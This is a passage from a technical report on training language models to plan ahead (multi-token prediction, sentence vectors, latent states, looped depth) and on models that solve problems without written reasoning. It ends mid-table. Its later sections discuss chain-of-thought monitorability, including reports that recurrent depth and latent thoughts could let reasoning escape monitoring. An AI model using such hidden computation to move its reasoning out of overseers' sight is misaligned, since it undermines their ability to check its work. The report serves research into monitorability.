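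In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models on 3-SAT, the task of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) compared several training methods on tasks including Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target.

| Study and task | Tokens ahead tried | Best |
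|---|---|---|
| Gloeckle and colleagues, MBPP and HumanEval | 1 to 8 | 4 |
| Gloeckle and colleagues, bytes | 1 to 32 bytes | 8 bytes |
| Huang and colleagues, 3-SAT | 1 to 7 | 7 |
| Czinczoll and colleagues, Countdown, parallel heads | 1, 4 and 8 | 8 |

The longest horizon tried helped on both puzzles, so the limit of the useful horizon may be higher for them. Long horizons probably help here partly because a puzzle's prompt tightly restricts the answer. In ordinary text, a token several places ahead often depends on choices that can't be predicted yet, and training on it then adds mostly noise.

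The benefit of predicting more tokens also depends on the design of the heads. Zhou, Shang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ECHO* that separate modules absorb much of the training signal, so little of it reaches the main model. They instead used the main model's last layer for all the predictions. With this design, going from one extra token to three raised the average score on 14 benchmarks by 0.63 points, compared with 0.16 for modules like DeepSeek's. Both gains are small, and three extra tokens make up only a short phrase.

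### Planning, denser training or speed

Gloeckle and colleagues, DeepSeek, and Huang and colleagues all tested their models with ordinary generation, one token at a time, so faster decoding can't explain the better scores.

A denser training signal is a more serious alternative explanation. Each token becomes a target n times instead of once, so a model may simply learn more from the same data. If so, the advantage should shrink as ordinary models get more training, and it often does. In Gloeckle and colleagues' experiments, the lead of multi-token models on MBPP fell from 3.8 points after 200 billion tokens to 2.4 after a trillion. Their advantage in summarising also narrowed with more data, and their advantage in mathematics reversed.

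But the additional signal is mostly noise. Teoh splits the error of a head that predicts several tokens ahead into two parts:

p − x = (p − q) + (q − x)

Here p is the head's prediction, x is the token that actually came, and q is the same model's later prediction of that token, made from the position just before it. The first part pulls the early prediction towards the later one. The second part is the error in the later prediction, including the randomness in which token came next. This second part accounts for about 80% of the extra training signal that reaches the main model, and its signal-to-noise ratio is about four times lower than the first part's.

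Teoh removed the second part from the signal to both the main model and the heads. Models with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on code without the extra heads, solved 39.0% of HumanEval problems within 64 attempts with ordinary training, 40.9% with standard multi-token training and 43.9% with the cleaner signal. So the useful part of the method seems to be that the model learns to anticipate its own predictions a few tokens later. This is closer to planning than to having more data, though a model can anticipate its own predictions without using them to choose the words in between.

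The strongest evidence for planning comes from puzzles. With seven heads, Huang and colleagues' models solved 87.5% of the 3-SAT problems, up from 10.4% with ordinary training. The gain on Countdown was much smaller, from 60.3% to 64.9%. They also designed a path-finding task on branching trees, where every step requires a choice and the shortcut of following the previous point doesn't work. Multi-token training still did better in most settings, so blocking the shortcut isn't its only advantage.

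Huang and colleagues prove how this happens for a two-layer transformer on a tiny star graph. Learning to predict the target with the second head, when the target is already in the prompt, trains the first layer to attend to it. The second layer can then trace one step back from the target. The second head helps because the model learns an easy part of the problem first, which fits Frydenlund's explanation of why ordinary training fails on such graphs.

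Czinczoll and colleagues also found that this training helped on puzzles but not on general text. Training models to predict eight tokens at once with parallel heads raised accuracy on Countdown from 46.4% to as much as 58.9%, and the target was more often still reachable after each step. In their models with about 1.5 billion parameters, the same kind of training made later tokens easier to read from the hidden states but the next token harder to predict. Scores on a broad set of language tests fell slightly with parallel heads and more with DeepSeek's version.

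Training models to predict several tokens at once seems to teach them to take later steps into account on puzzles. The evidence is much weaker for ordinary language, because the gains are modest and a denser training signal explains many of them. *Internal Planning in Language Models* also found that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. Nobody has shown a clear benefit beyond about a dozen tokens, so even the favourable results concern phrases more than whole sentences.

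## Training a model to predict a whole sentence or a summary of what follows

Multi-token prediction still trains a model on exact tokens. If a text says that a meeting "starts at nine", training penalises a model for expecting "begins at 9 a.m." much as if it had expected something false. Iyer, Somani and colleagues argue in *Beyond Tokens* that this biases models towards surface form over meaning. The alternative is to train the model to predict a vector or another kind of summary of the coming text, which keeps the content and drops most of the wording. This is the most direct way to train a model on complete thoughts.

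Some models generate a vector for a whole sentence and then turn it into words, which fixes the sentence's content before its first token. Others write one token at a time and use a summary of what follows only as an extra target during training.

### One vector per sentence

Barrault, Duquenne and colleagues (2024), in *Large Concept Models*, describe a model from Meta that predicts the next sentence as a single vector. It relies on SONAR, the same system that Pochinkov and colleagues used to turn vectors back into paragraphs. The model works like this:

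1. A program splits the text into sentences of at most about 200 characters.
2. SONAR's encoder turns each sentence into a vector.
3. A transformer takes the vectors of all the sentences so far and predicts the vector of the next one.
4. SONAR's decoder turns the predicted vector into words, and the transformer goes on to the next sentence.

Training leaves SONAR unchanged, and the transformer processes sentence vectors rather than words. Because SONAR maps sentences in 200 languages into the same vector space, a transformer trained only on English could also summarise news in Vietnamese and Burmese.

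The simplest way to train the transformer is to minimise the squared distance between the predicted vector and the real one. But many sentences can follow the same text. If a story is equally likely to continue with "The door opened" or "The phone rang", training pushes the prediction towards the point halfway between their vectors, which has the lowest expected loss but may not correspond to any sentence. For example, if the two sentences were at 0 and 1 on a line, always predicting 0.5 would give a squared error of 0.25, while picking one of the two at random would give 0.5 on average.

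### Getting the model to choose

Barrault and colleagues compared this loss with two remedies, using models of about 1.6 billion parameters. In a diffusion model, the prediction starts as random noise, which a network removes in 40 steps, using the earlier sentences as a guide. Different starting noise can lead to different sentences, so the model can produce one of them. The quantised models build the vector as a sum of 64 parts, each taken from a list of 8,192 standard vectors, and can sample each part as an ordinary model samples each token.

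They then trained the models to write stories and scored each story on its overlap with a reference story and on its coherence.

| Model | Overlap (ROUGE-L) | Coherence (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 23.7 | 0.48 |
| Quantised, trained to name each part | 28.0 | 0.70 |
| Quantised, trained on distance | 30.9 | 0.85 |
| Diffusion, one network | 33.4 | 0.97 |
| Diffusion, two networks | 33.6 | 0.94 |
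| Ordinary language model, 1.4 billion parameters | 34.9 | 0.98 |

The squared-distance model did badly even though its vectors were the closest to the real ones. On web text, their average distance from the real vectors was 0.204, compared with 0.265 for the diffusion model with two networks. But after SONAR decoded the predictions into text and re-encoded it, both models had a distance of 0.261. Barrault and colleagues suggest that the squared-distance model was predicting averages, which the decoder replaced with nearby sentences. Those sentences had little to do with the story so far. Giving GPT-2 the preceding text made them slightly harder for it to predict.

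The squared-distance model is also the only one in the table that composes a whole sentence in one pass, through 32 layers. The diffusion model with two networks runs five layers once and then another 13 layers 40 times, for a total of 525 sequential layers before the decoder writes anything. The ordinary model in the table runs its 24 layers once per token, or 480 layers for a 20-token sentence. The diffusion model therefore fixes the content of a sentence in advance, but this takes about as much serial computation as the ordinary model needs to write the sentence.

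The model in *SONAR-LLM* still predicts a sentence vector, but its loss is computed on words. SONAR's frozen decoder turns the vector into token probabilities, and training backpropagates the ordinary next-token loss through the decoder to the model. The vector only has to lead the decoder to give the right words a high probability, rather than match one particular sentence, so the decoder can choose between door and phone as it writes. This method removes the 40 diffusion steps, but the vector may leave that choice open.

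### Choosing a phrase in one step

The model in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the choice in a single step, although each of its vectors stands for only four tokens. A transformer processes the text so far, and a small network combines the transformer's last hidden state with random noise to produce the next vector. The noise determines which continuation the model produces, much as the random numbers in the input do in *Parallel Token Prediction for Language Models*.

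Their loss, the energy loss, compares several predictions made with different noise:

loss = 2 × (average distance from the predictions to the target) − (average distance between the predictions)

In the earlier example with two sentences at 0 and 1, a model that always predicts 0.5 is half a unit from the target and its prediction never varies, so its loss is 2 × ½ − 0 = 1. A model that predicts 0 half the time and 1 half the time is also half a unit from the target on average, but its predictions are half a unit apart on average, so its loss is 2 × ½ − ½ = ½. The model now does better by choosing real continuations in the right proportions than by predicting their average.

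In training, Shao and colleagues draw eight predictions at every step. They also tried a diffusion network, which scored worse and needed many steps. A related method, flow matching, came close to its best quality in four steps but scored slightly below the energy loss. So a model can avoid averaging without a long series of steps, at least for a phrase. Nobody seems to have shown this for a whole sentence.

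### Vectors that decode into the wrong words

A predicted vector is never exactly right, and a small error can make the decoder write something unrelated. Barrault and colleagues measured this by adding noise to the vectors of 50 million pieces of text. The noise damaged long sentences most, and the most fragile 5% of texts were largely links, references, identifiers and numbers. Short technical phrases could also be more fragile than everyday phrases of the same length. This is a problem for planning a complete thought because an error in a number or a name can make a sentence false.

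Their main remedy was to train SONAR's decoder further on noisy vectors. The decoder then lost quality more slowly as the noise increased and reproduced clean sentences better. On news articles, its score for word overlap with the original rose from 75.9 to 87.6 out of 100.

Shao and colleagues had the same problem with much shorter texts. Ten numbers were enough to store four tokens and recover more than 99.9% of them, but this encoding was so brittle that training a language model to predict it was practically impossible. They therefore used 128 numbers and made the encoding redundant. The encoder gives a range for each number, and the decoder has to work from a value picked at random from each range. During training, they also blanked out 15% of the numbers and 15% of the input tokens. The decoder still recovered over 99.9% of the tokens.

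This remedy caused a new problem, known as posterior collapse. To keep the vectors smooth, training penalises the encoder when a number's range departs from a standard bell curve. A number that is pure noise incurs no penalty but carries no information about the text, and 71 of the 128 numbers ended up that way. Shao and colleagues fixed this by setting a floor on the penalty for each number, so that reducing the penalty all the way to zero brings no benefit in training.

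They needed a new score to compare versions, because a model that outputs vectors doesn't give probabilities for tokens. They draw two continuations from the model, add a point for each one that matches the real text, and subtract a point if the two match each other. The score, BrierLM, combines the results for stretches of one to four tokens on a scale from 0 to 100. In ordinary models it follows the usual loss closely, with a correlation of −0.97. The plain encoding scored 3.99, the smoothed version with collapsed numbers scored 3.48, and the version with the floor scored 4.13. Also blanking out numbers and tokens raised the score to 4.70.

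### What predicting vectors gains at equal cost

Predicting four tokens per step saves computation, so a model can be larger without using more compute. Shao and colleagues compared three sizes of their model, CALM, with three ordinary transformers.

| Model | Parameters | Training operations (10²⁰) | Operations per generated token (10⁸) | BrierLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 281 million | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.05 |
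| Ordinary | 465 million | 11.9 | 7.9 | 7.07 |
| Ordinary | 849 million | 22.5 | 15.0 | 8.98 |
| CALM | 371 million | 3.7 | 2.9 | 5.72 |
| CALM | 735 million | 7.7 | 4.6 | 6.58 |
| CALM | 1.82 billion | 19.5 | 9.4 | 8.53 |

Linear interpolation between the nearest ordinary models gives a rough comparison at equal training compute. An ordinary model would score about 6.3 with the training compute of the middle CALM model, which scored 6.6, and about 8.4 with that of the largest, which scored 8.5. CALM's advantage is therefore small in training, but it is larger in generation, where an ordinary model using as much compute per token as the largest CALM model would score about 7.5.

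These gains come from taking fewer steps, not from vectors being a better target. With one token per vector, CALM did worse than an ordinary model and used more compute. With eight tokens per vector, quality fell noticeably, which Shao and colleagues attribute to the models being too small. CALM also did worse when it took its own vectors as input, so the final version turns each vector into the tokens of the next phrase and uses those tokens as input for the following step.

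CALM still does much better than earlier attempts. The review *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate that one language model built on continuous vectors was 64 times less efficient to train than an ordinary one.

Barrault and colleagues also trained a sentence model with seven billion parameters on 2.7 trillion tokens, or 142 billion sentences. They compared it with instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Mistral and Llama of similar size. On two sets of news articles, its summaries overlapped more with human-written ones than the other models' summaries did. It scored 36.5 on CNN/DailyMail, where the others scored 31.1 to 36.1, and 23.7 on XSum, where they scored 18.2 to 21.2.

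However, automatic judges rated its summaries as less fluent and as missing more of the main ideas. Barrault and colleagues suggest that such judges may be biased towards text from ordinary language models, because they also rated human summaries below those models' summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, human summaries did score lower for fluency (0.85) than the three ordinary models (0.96 to 0.97), but the sentence model scored lower still (0.77). On XSum, human summaries scored 0.99 for fluency, higher than any model's, and the sentence model scored 0.68, so bias can't explain the whole difference.

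The sentence model's results were weaker on long texts, where planning by the sentence should help most. When expanding CNN/DailyMail summaries into articles, it had the lowest overlap with the originals and by far the lowest fluency, at 0.47 compared with 0.84 to 0.96 for the other models. When summarising documents of about 5,000 words to a twentieth of their length, it scored 26.9, slightly ahead of Gemma and clearly ahead of Mistral but far behind Llama's 37.7. Its training data contained few long documents, which may explain part of the gap.

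### Summaries that only guide training

A model can learn from summaries of later text and still write one token at a time. *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction* (Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gave ordinary models one extra output head that predicts a summary of the coming text, and discarded the head after training. The model never has to turn the predicted summary into words, so this method avoids both averaging and brittle vectors. For example, the head can give "York" and "Angeles" 50% each without doing any harm.

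Researchers have tried two kinds of summary. The simpler is a bag of words, which records which tokens appear in the next 12 or 100 but not where. The head predicts whether each token in the vocabulary will appear, and the loss can give more weight to informative words than to common ones. For the other kind, a second language model is trained to process text from the last token to the first, and its hidden state serves as the summary. The loss is the squared distance between that state and the head's prediction.

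What the model learns depends on the summary it predicts. On a star graph with branches 7-4-9-2 and 7-1-5-8, a model going from 7 to the target, 8, must first predict 1, which requires tracing two steps back from 8. A bag-of-words summary of the path also contains 5 and 8. The 8 is in the prompt and the 5 is one step back from it, so the model can learn these easier steps first. Frydenlund found that ordinary training lacks these easier steps. With this summary, a small transformer perfectly solved graphs with two branches of length six or eight, while ordinary training and training with one extra token both failed.

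Predicting a bag of words helps less when most of the coming text is irrelevant. Mahajan and colleagues showed this with a version of Nagarajan and colleagues' task of listing some children and then their parent. They strung several unrelated families together, so the bag also contained names from the other families. Predicting the bag sped up learning when there were few families, but the advantage disappeared with more than six. The backward model helped however many families there were, because it learns to predict one token from the text after it and so isn't trained to keep information that doesn't help predict that token.

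In "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant", the backward model has already read "accountant" when it predicts "an", so its hidden state should represent whatever in the later text determines the article. The main model has to predict that state at "is", before it writes "an" or "accountant", and it needs the same information for backward planning. Mahajan and colleagues report benchmark scores but no tests for planned words, so it isn't clear whether their models plan more in this sense.

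They trained models with eight billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The two ARC tests below are multiple-choice. For the mathematics and programming tests, the figure is the percentage of problems solved within 16 attempts.

| Test | Next token only | One extra token | Bag of words, 100 tokens | Backward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 71.8 | 73.6 | 66.2 | 76.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.1 | 55.2 | 45.9 | 55.9 |
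| GSM8K (mathematics) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 71.4 | 70.5 |
| MATH | 34.2 | 30.9 | 33.1 | 35.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 65.7 | 67.2 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 50.0 | 54.1 |

The backward model's summaries did best or tied for best on five of the six tests. Shortening the bag to 12 tokens removed most of its losses on ARC. Predicting a random token from the next 32 scored eight points lower on GSM8K and 17 lower on ARC-Easy than predicting the token after the next one, so looking further ahead doesn't help by itself.

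The comparison isn't at equal compute, though. The backward model is as large as the main one and trains for as long, so the method roughly doubles the compute used in training. Mahajan and colleagues argue that this is reasonable now that developers are short of new text and not of computing power. But they didn't test how much an ordinary model would gain from twice the compute on the same text. At three billion parameters, the method scored 2.6 points higher than ordinary training on GSM8K and 1.4 points higher on ARC-Easy, and made almost no difference on the other tests.

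### Predicting the model's own next state

An ordinary transformer doesn't have to gather everything important into one hidden state, because later passes can look up earlier positions through attention. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a loss that pushes it to do so. A small network receives the last-layer hidden state at one position and the token that comes next, and has to predict the hidden state at the next position. The full loss is

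L = L_token + a × D(hₜ₊₁, ĥₜ₊₁) + b × K

Here L_token is the ordinary next-token loss, hₜ₊₁ is the real hidden state, ĥₜ₊₁ is the small network's prediction, and D measures the distance between them. K measures the difference between the token probabilities that the two states produce, and a and b are weights. The small network can also be applied repeatedly, so that it learns to predict several steps ahead.

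If the model does all this correctly, one hidden state is enough to continue the text. The state gives the probabilities for the next token, the small network uses the chosen token to compute the next state, and the two steps repeat. Teoh and colleagues prove that such a state, which they call a belief state, contains everything in the earlier text that matters for predicting the rest.

A belief state is different from a plan. After "The concert is in", it may have to represent both New York and Los Angeles, with their probabilities, and it becomes definite only when the next token arrives. The method has no averaging problem because the small network receives the actual next token, so there is only one correct next state.

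The model could make its hidden states easy to predict by making them all alike, which is called representational collapse. The next-token loss already prevents complete collapse, because identical states couldn't predict different tokens. Teoh and colleagues also block the gradient from the real hidden state, so that training moves the prediction towards the target without moving the target, and this improved their results. Meta's sentence model doesn't have this problem, because its targets come from SONAR, which stays fixed during training.

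The gains on puzzles were large. With 200,000 training graphs, the method solved nearly all star graphs with up to seven branches. On Countdown, ordinary training solved 33.1% of problems, predicting the next state solved 54.8%, and multi-token prediction with one extra token solved 39.2%. The difference between the last two methods almost vanished when both predicted eight steps ahead, at 58.7% and 57.3%.

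The effect on ordinary language was slight. Teoh and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Training them to predict states two steps ahead raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 58.8% to 59.2%, while predicting one step ahead didn't change it. Next-token prediction became slightly worse, but less so than when models were trained with multi-token prediction.

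The hidden states contained more information about later tokens. In models trained on children's stories, probes predicted tokens up to 20 places ahead better than in ordinary models, while multi-token prediction helped only at short range. The small network could also draft text from one hidden state without running the main model again. On passages from books, the main model accepted an average of 4.9 drafted tokens after the next one, although training had covered only two steps. The small network chooses each drafted token in turn, so the drafts don't show that the first hidden state had already fixed the phrase.

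Teoh and colleagues tested the small network on the problem of the five cups. A two-layer transformer that they trained on sequences of 12 shuffles failed on longer ones. But the small network, starting from the transformer's first hidden state and updating it once per shuffle, tracked 36 shuffles with over 95% accuracy. It had learned a rule that it could apply repeatedly, whereas the transformer had a fixed number of layers.

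### Plans that come before the words

Other designs give the model a separate place for its plan. *Semformer* (2024) inserts planning tokens and trains the model to predict, at these tokens, an autoencoder's compressed version of the text that follows. The model solved the path-finding puzzle almost perfectly, and the method also helped in training on ordinary web text, but the paper leaves larger models to future work. In Mahajan and colleagues' method, the model instead has to predict a summary at every position.

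Cornille and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Plan for Language Modeling from Unlabeled Data*, use a planner outside the language model. They group the sentence vectors of a large text collection, and the centre of each group becomes an "abstract writing action", roughly a type of sentence. At each sentence boundary, the planner predicts the next action, and the language model adds that action's vector to every token of the sentence it is writing. Because the planner chooses from a finite list, it can give two different actions a probability of 50% each instead of averaging them. However, a sentence's type contains much less information than the sentence itself.

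*Learning to Plan Long-Term for Language Modeling* (2024) extends the planner to several sentences and samples several possible paths, so the language model can account for different futures. Barrault and colleagues also designed a version of their model that predicts an extra vector at each paragraph break as a plan for the sentences that follow, then generates those sentences with the plan as input.

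Latent thought models, introduced in 2025, give each text its own set of vectors and train a decoder to write the text from them. During training, a few steps of optimisation find the vectors for each text, much as in the experiments that compressed 1,568 tokens into one vector. A penalty keeps the vectors close to a fixed probability distribution, so the model can write new texts from vectors sampled from that distribution.

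### Newer versions and larger models

*Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) trains a model to predict "concepts" from a finite set, each covering several tokens. In one comparison, versions with two, six and ten layers for concepts gained 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2 points respectively in average benchmark score. The language-modelling loss improved more on longer texts, as one would expect if the concepts help with distant connections.

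*Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026), from the AI company Nous Research, also uses a bag of tokens as the target. If the bag holds s tokens, the model should give each of them a probability of 1/s. This needs no extra head and makes training more efficient, but it discards the order of the tokens, so the model learns which tokens are coming without learning how to arrange them. Nous Research explains that sampling from such a model mixes several positions together and produces noise.

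Unlike multi-token prediction, none of these methods is publicly known to have been used in a leading model. The two largest models described here are Meta's, with seven billion parameters, and Mahajan and colleagues', with eight billion. Teoh and colleagues expect larger models to need a more powerful network for predicting the next state, and don't yet know which parts of their loss will still matter at that size.

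## Hard problems answered without written reasoning, and models with extra depth

Leading commercial models are far larger than the models in those experiments, and they solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tracks this ability when it tests models before their release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest results.

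The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier.

Both times are estimates of difficulty and don't measure how long the model takes. A student's 40 minutes include false starts and checking, so they don't convert into a number of dependent steps. A model may also have seen the problem, or a very similar one, during training. It could then recall the answer and appear to have done 40 minutes of work.

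### A wider range of tasks

Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* applies the same idea to 43 benchmarks, which the models answer without chain of thought ("no-CoT"). A model's 50% time horizon is the typical time people need for tasks the model gets right half the time. Across 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, the horizon doubled about once a year and reached roughly three minutes.

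*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* repeats the measurement for Astra on 37 benchmarks from the same suite. In 31 of them, the answer is a single token. The researchers instructed Astra not to plan or use scratch space and to give the answer as the first token of its reply, and they confirmed that it produced no hidden reasoning tokens. They estimated its horizon at 15 to 40 minutes, consistent with the UK institute's earlier estimate of 30 minutes. The researchers had forecast 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

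However, their estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail long tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and the suite has few long tasks, so the results alone can't show how quickly success falls as tasks take humans longer. A curve fitted to the real results gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and counted Astra as failing all of them. This lowered the horizon to 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. With only one imaginary benchmark, the horizon would be over an hour, and without the ten real benchmarks on which Astra scored at least 98%, it would be 9 minutes.

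A commenter asked what justified the assumption, since the fitted curve didn't predict those failures. The researchers replied that Astra already fails many short puzzles, so it would surely fail some very long tasks. That is plausible, but a result that depends on it only loosely supports the institute's figure. The horizon also shrinks to about a minute and a half if Astra has to be right 80% of the time.

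The differences between tasks are more informative than the average.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract patterns) | 1% | 55% | 6 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Tower of London (moving balls between pegs) | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
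| KenKen (number grids with arithmetic rules) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

The same model, answering the same way, has a horizon about a hundred times as long in mathematics as on KenKen. Astra received a new system prompt that helped it answer without reasoning, which makes the comparison between the two models a little less even.

### Why this isn't a single pass

A model that writes no reasoning still runs a decoder pass at every position of the question. In these passes, it can compute and cache quantities that the final pass can use to produce the answer.

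Each token of the answer adds another pass, which can use the tokens before it. This matters little for an answer as short as "2870", but a great deal for longer ones. On programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, Astra solved 79% with no reasoning before the program. But the first lines of a program commit the model to a method, and the model uses them to write the rest, so the program itself partly acts as written reasoning.

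The benchmarks with one-token answers are therefore a stricter test. The model has no earlier answer tokens to draw on, though it can still use computation from its passes over the question.

### Filler tokens

If the passes over the prompt perform useful computation, extra positions might help even when their text is meaningless. The researchers tested this by adding filler tokens, which contain no information about the problem, after each question, in the form of a line of counting numbers ("1, 2, 3" and so on).

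On competition mathematics, where Astra scored 77.1% without filler, the gains were as follows:

| Filler tokens | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 9.5 |
| 500 | 12.4 |
| 1,000 | 11.6 |

The gain most likely comes from the computation Astra does at the added positions. The effect isn't general, since filler added at most 4.5 points on the Hash benchmark, and ten filler tokens lowered the score on one other benchmark by 14 points.

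Filler makes the computation wider but not deeper, because attention still can't carry a result from a late layer back to an earlier one. The extra width gives the model room to do more in parallel, such as trying several methods or checking several cases.

### Forty minutes and seven steps

These results seem hard to reconcile with the results on Xu and colleagues' star graphs, where GPT-5.4 managed at most seven steps without written reasoning. Some of the difference is due to Astra being a later model. The time a person takes to solve a problem is also a poor measure of how many steps must be done in sequence.

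Take a problem that requires the sum of the squares from 1 to 20. Someone who adds them in order does 19 additions, each of which needs the previous total. A model can compute all 20 squares in parallel, add them in pairs, add the results in pairs, and finish in five rounds. If it remembers the formula n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/6, it only has to work out

20 × 21 × 41 / 6 = 2,870

A student may also spend most of the 40 minutes looking for a method. A model trained on a huge number of solved problems may recognise one straight away and then need only a short calculation. Star graphs remove both advantages, because their labels are random and there is nothing to remember.

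Astra's weak results on KenKen and sudoku fit this explanation. Every grid is new, and each number placed changes what can go elsewhere. But accuracy alone can't show how Astra reached its answers, and Astra may fail at these puzzles for other reasons, such as difficulty reading a grid from a line of text.

Nobody seems to have published star-graph results for Astra. The nearest test is N-hop lookup, in which each look-up depends on the result of the one before. Astra got every answer right, with chains of up to ten look-ups, while GPT-5.5 got 63% right. So Astra can handle longer chains than the seven steps GPT-5.4 managed, at least on a task where the question makes clear what to look up. A star graph also requires the model to work out that it should start from the target. Ten look-ups also don't have to take ten rounds, because a model that combines neighbouring links can cover them in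 four.

The researchers also list Hash among the tasks that need serial reasoning, but Astra scored only 20% on it, up from 4% for GPT-5.5. Astra's perfect score on look-ups therefore doesn't extend to every task with a long chain of steps.

### What better pretraining adds

OpenAI has studied where the ability to answer without reasoning comes from. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models do better at it when their perplexity after pretraining is lower, and that some changes in architecture help too. Perplexity is another way to express the loss in next-token prediction:

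perplexity = e^(average penalty per token)

An average penalty of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same link and calls the correlation strong.

Next-token prediction might have this effect because texts often state a result without the working behind it. A model that can compute "2,870" within its layers gets a lower penalty when that number appears. Teacher forcing doesn't prevent this, because training rewards the model for predicting the next token.

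But a model's perplexity also falls when it learns more facts and standard methods, which would raise scores on many of these benchmarks without lengthening any chain of dependent steps. Models with lower perplexity are also often larger and deeper. The finding suggests that the ability will keep growing as developers improve pretraining, even if they don't aim for it, but it doesn't show how much of the growth is recall and how much is computation.

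### Recurrent depth and GPT-6 Astra

Developers can also give a model more depth by running some of its layers several times for each token. Such a model is called a looped transformer, or a model with recurrent depth. If GPT-J ran blocks 11 to 20 three times instead of once, every token would go through 48 blocks instead of 28, and the model would need no new parameters. It would still need as much computation as a 48-block model, so looping saves parameter memory but not time.

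Repeating a model's layers adds serial computation, unlike adding filler tokens. A model that loops a fixed number of times is still limited in how many serial steps it can take, but the limit is higher because each repetition acts as additional layers. There is no fixed limit if the model can keep looping for as long as a problem requires.

Looped language models date back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes the Ouro family as the only current open models that both reason well and let researchers vary the number of loops.

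Shortly before Astra's release, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded the next day. In the Chinese translation of his statement in IT之家's *OpenAI首席科学家回应“AI推理不透明”争议* (2026), he says that the computation graph of OpenAI's most advanced models, including Astra, is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. The depth of a computation graph is the number of operations that have to run in order between input and output.

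Pachocki's statement implies a limit on Astra's extra depth, but it doesn't specify the number of loops or attribute any of Astra's gains to looping.

The effect of doubling the number of layers depends on what the model has learned to do with them. If each layer carries out one step, twice as many layers allow twice as many steps. If the model combines steps in pairs, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, going from 32 layers to 64 raises the limit from about 107 steps to about 28,000.

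The benchmark results are compatible with extra depth having helped. Astra scored an average of 50 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the five tests of abstract reasoning, which include N-hop lookup. On the seven tests of mathematics and science, the average gain was 14 points, though GPT-5.5 scored close to 100% on two of them, which left little room for improvement. Better pretraining could produce a similar pattern, so the scores don't show how much looping contributed.

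Short written reasoning is even weaker evidence. Some observers took the brevity of Astra's written reasoning as a sign that the model was reasoning silently in its loops. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka disagrees, in an article that appeared in Chinese as 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. He attributes the brevity to a stronger model making fewer mistakes and so having less to correct. In OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 family, the Luna model needs 80% more tokens than Sol for similar performance, but nobody takes that difference as evidence of hidden reasoning in Sol.

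### Feeding a hidden state back in

Looping repeats layers within a pass. Coconut, a method introduced in 2024, instead adds whole passes without having the model write tokens between them. It feeds the last hidden state back in as the next input, replacing a sampled token, which would carry far less information than the hidden state. Each of these fed-back states, called continuous thoughts, takes a full pass and adds a full set of layers to the serial computation.

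A continuous thought doesn't have to correspond to a single word, so it can represent several possible next steps at once. On a star graph, for example, it could in principle represent several branches, while a written token would have to name one point. Models don't learn to use such thoughts by themselves, though. Coconut starts from training examples with written reasoning and gradually replaces the written steps with continuous ones.

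Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, developed a related method, PLaT, that separates planning from writing. It has two networks:

- The planner starts from the question's last hidden state and produces a series of vectors, each from the question and the vectors before it.
- The decoder turns each vector into up to eight tokens of text. It sees only that vector and the tokens it has just written from it.

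Training adjusts both networks so that the decoder reproduces the written solution, one segment at a time. The planner never receives the decoder's text, so it can continue its chain of vectors even if the decoder writes nothing. Coconut uses a preset number of thoughts, whereas PLaT keeps producing them until the decoded text contains "The answer is:" and a complete answer.

This is close to literally planning a phrase before writing it, since one vector has to hold the content of up to eight tokens. A whole solution still takes a series of passes.

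Wang and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, to compare PLaT with ordinary written reasoning, Coconut and CODI. CODI trains a model's continuous thoughts to match the hidden states of a model that writes its reasoning. The researchers counted passes and measured times with GPT-2. The last column shows the share of problems for which at least one of 128 attempts was right.

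| Method | Passes per question | Time (ms) | GPT-2, one attempt | Llama 1B, one attempt | Llama 1B, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
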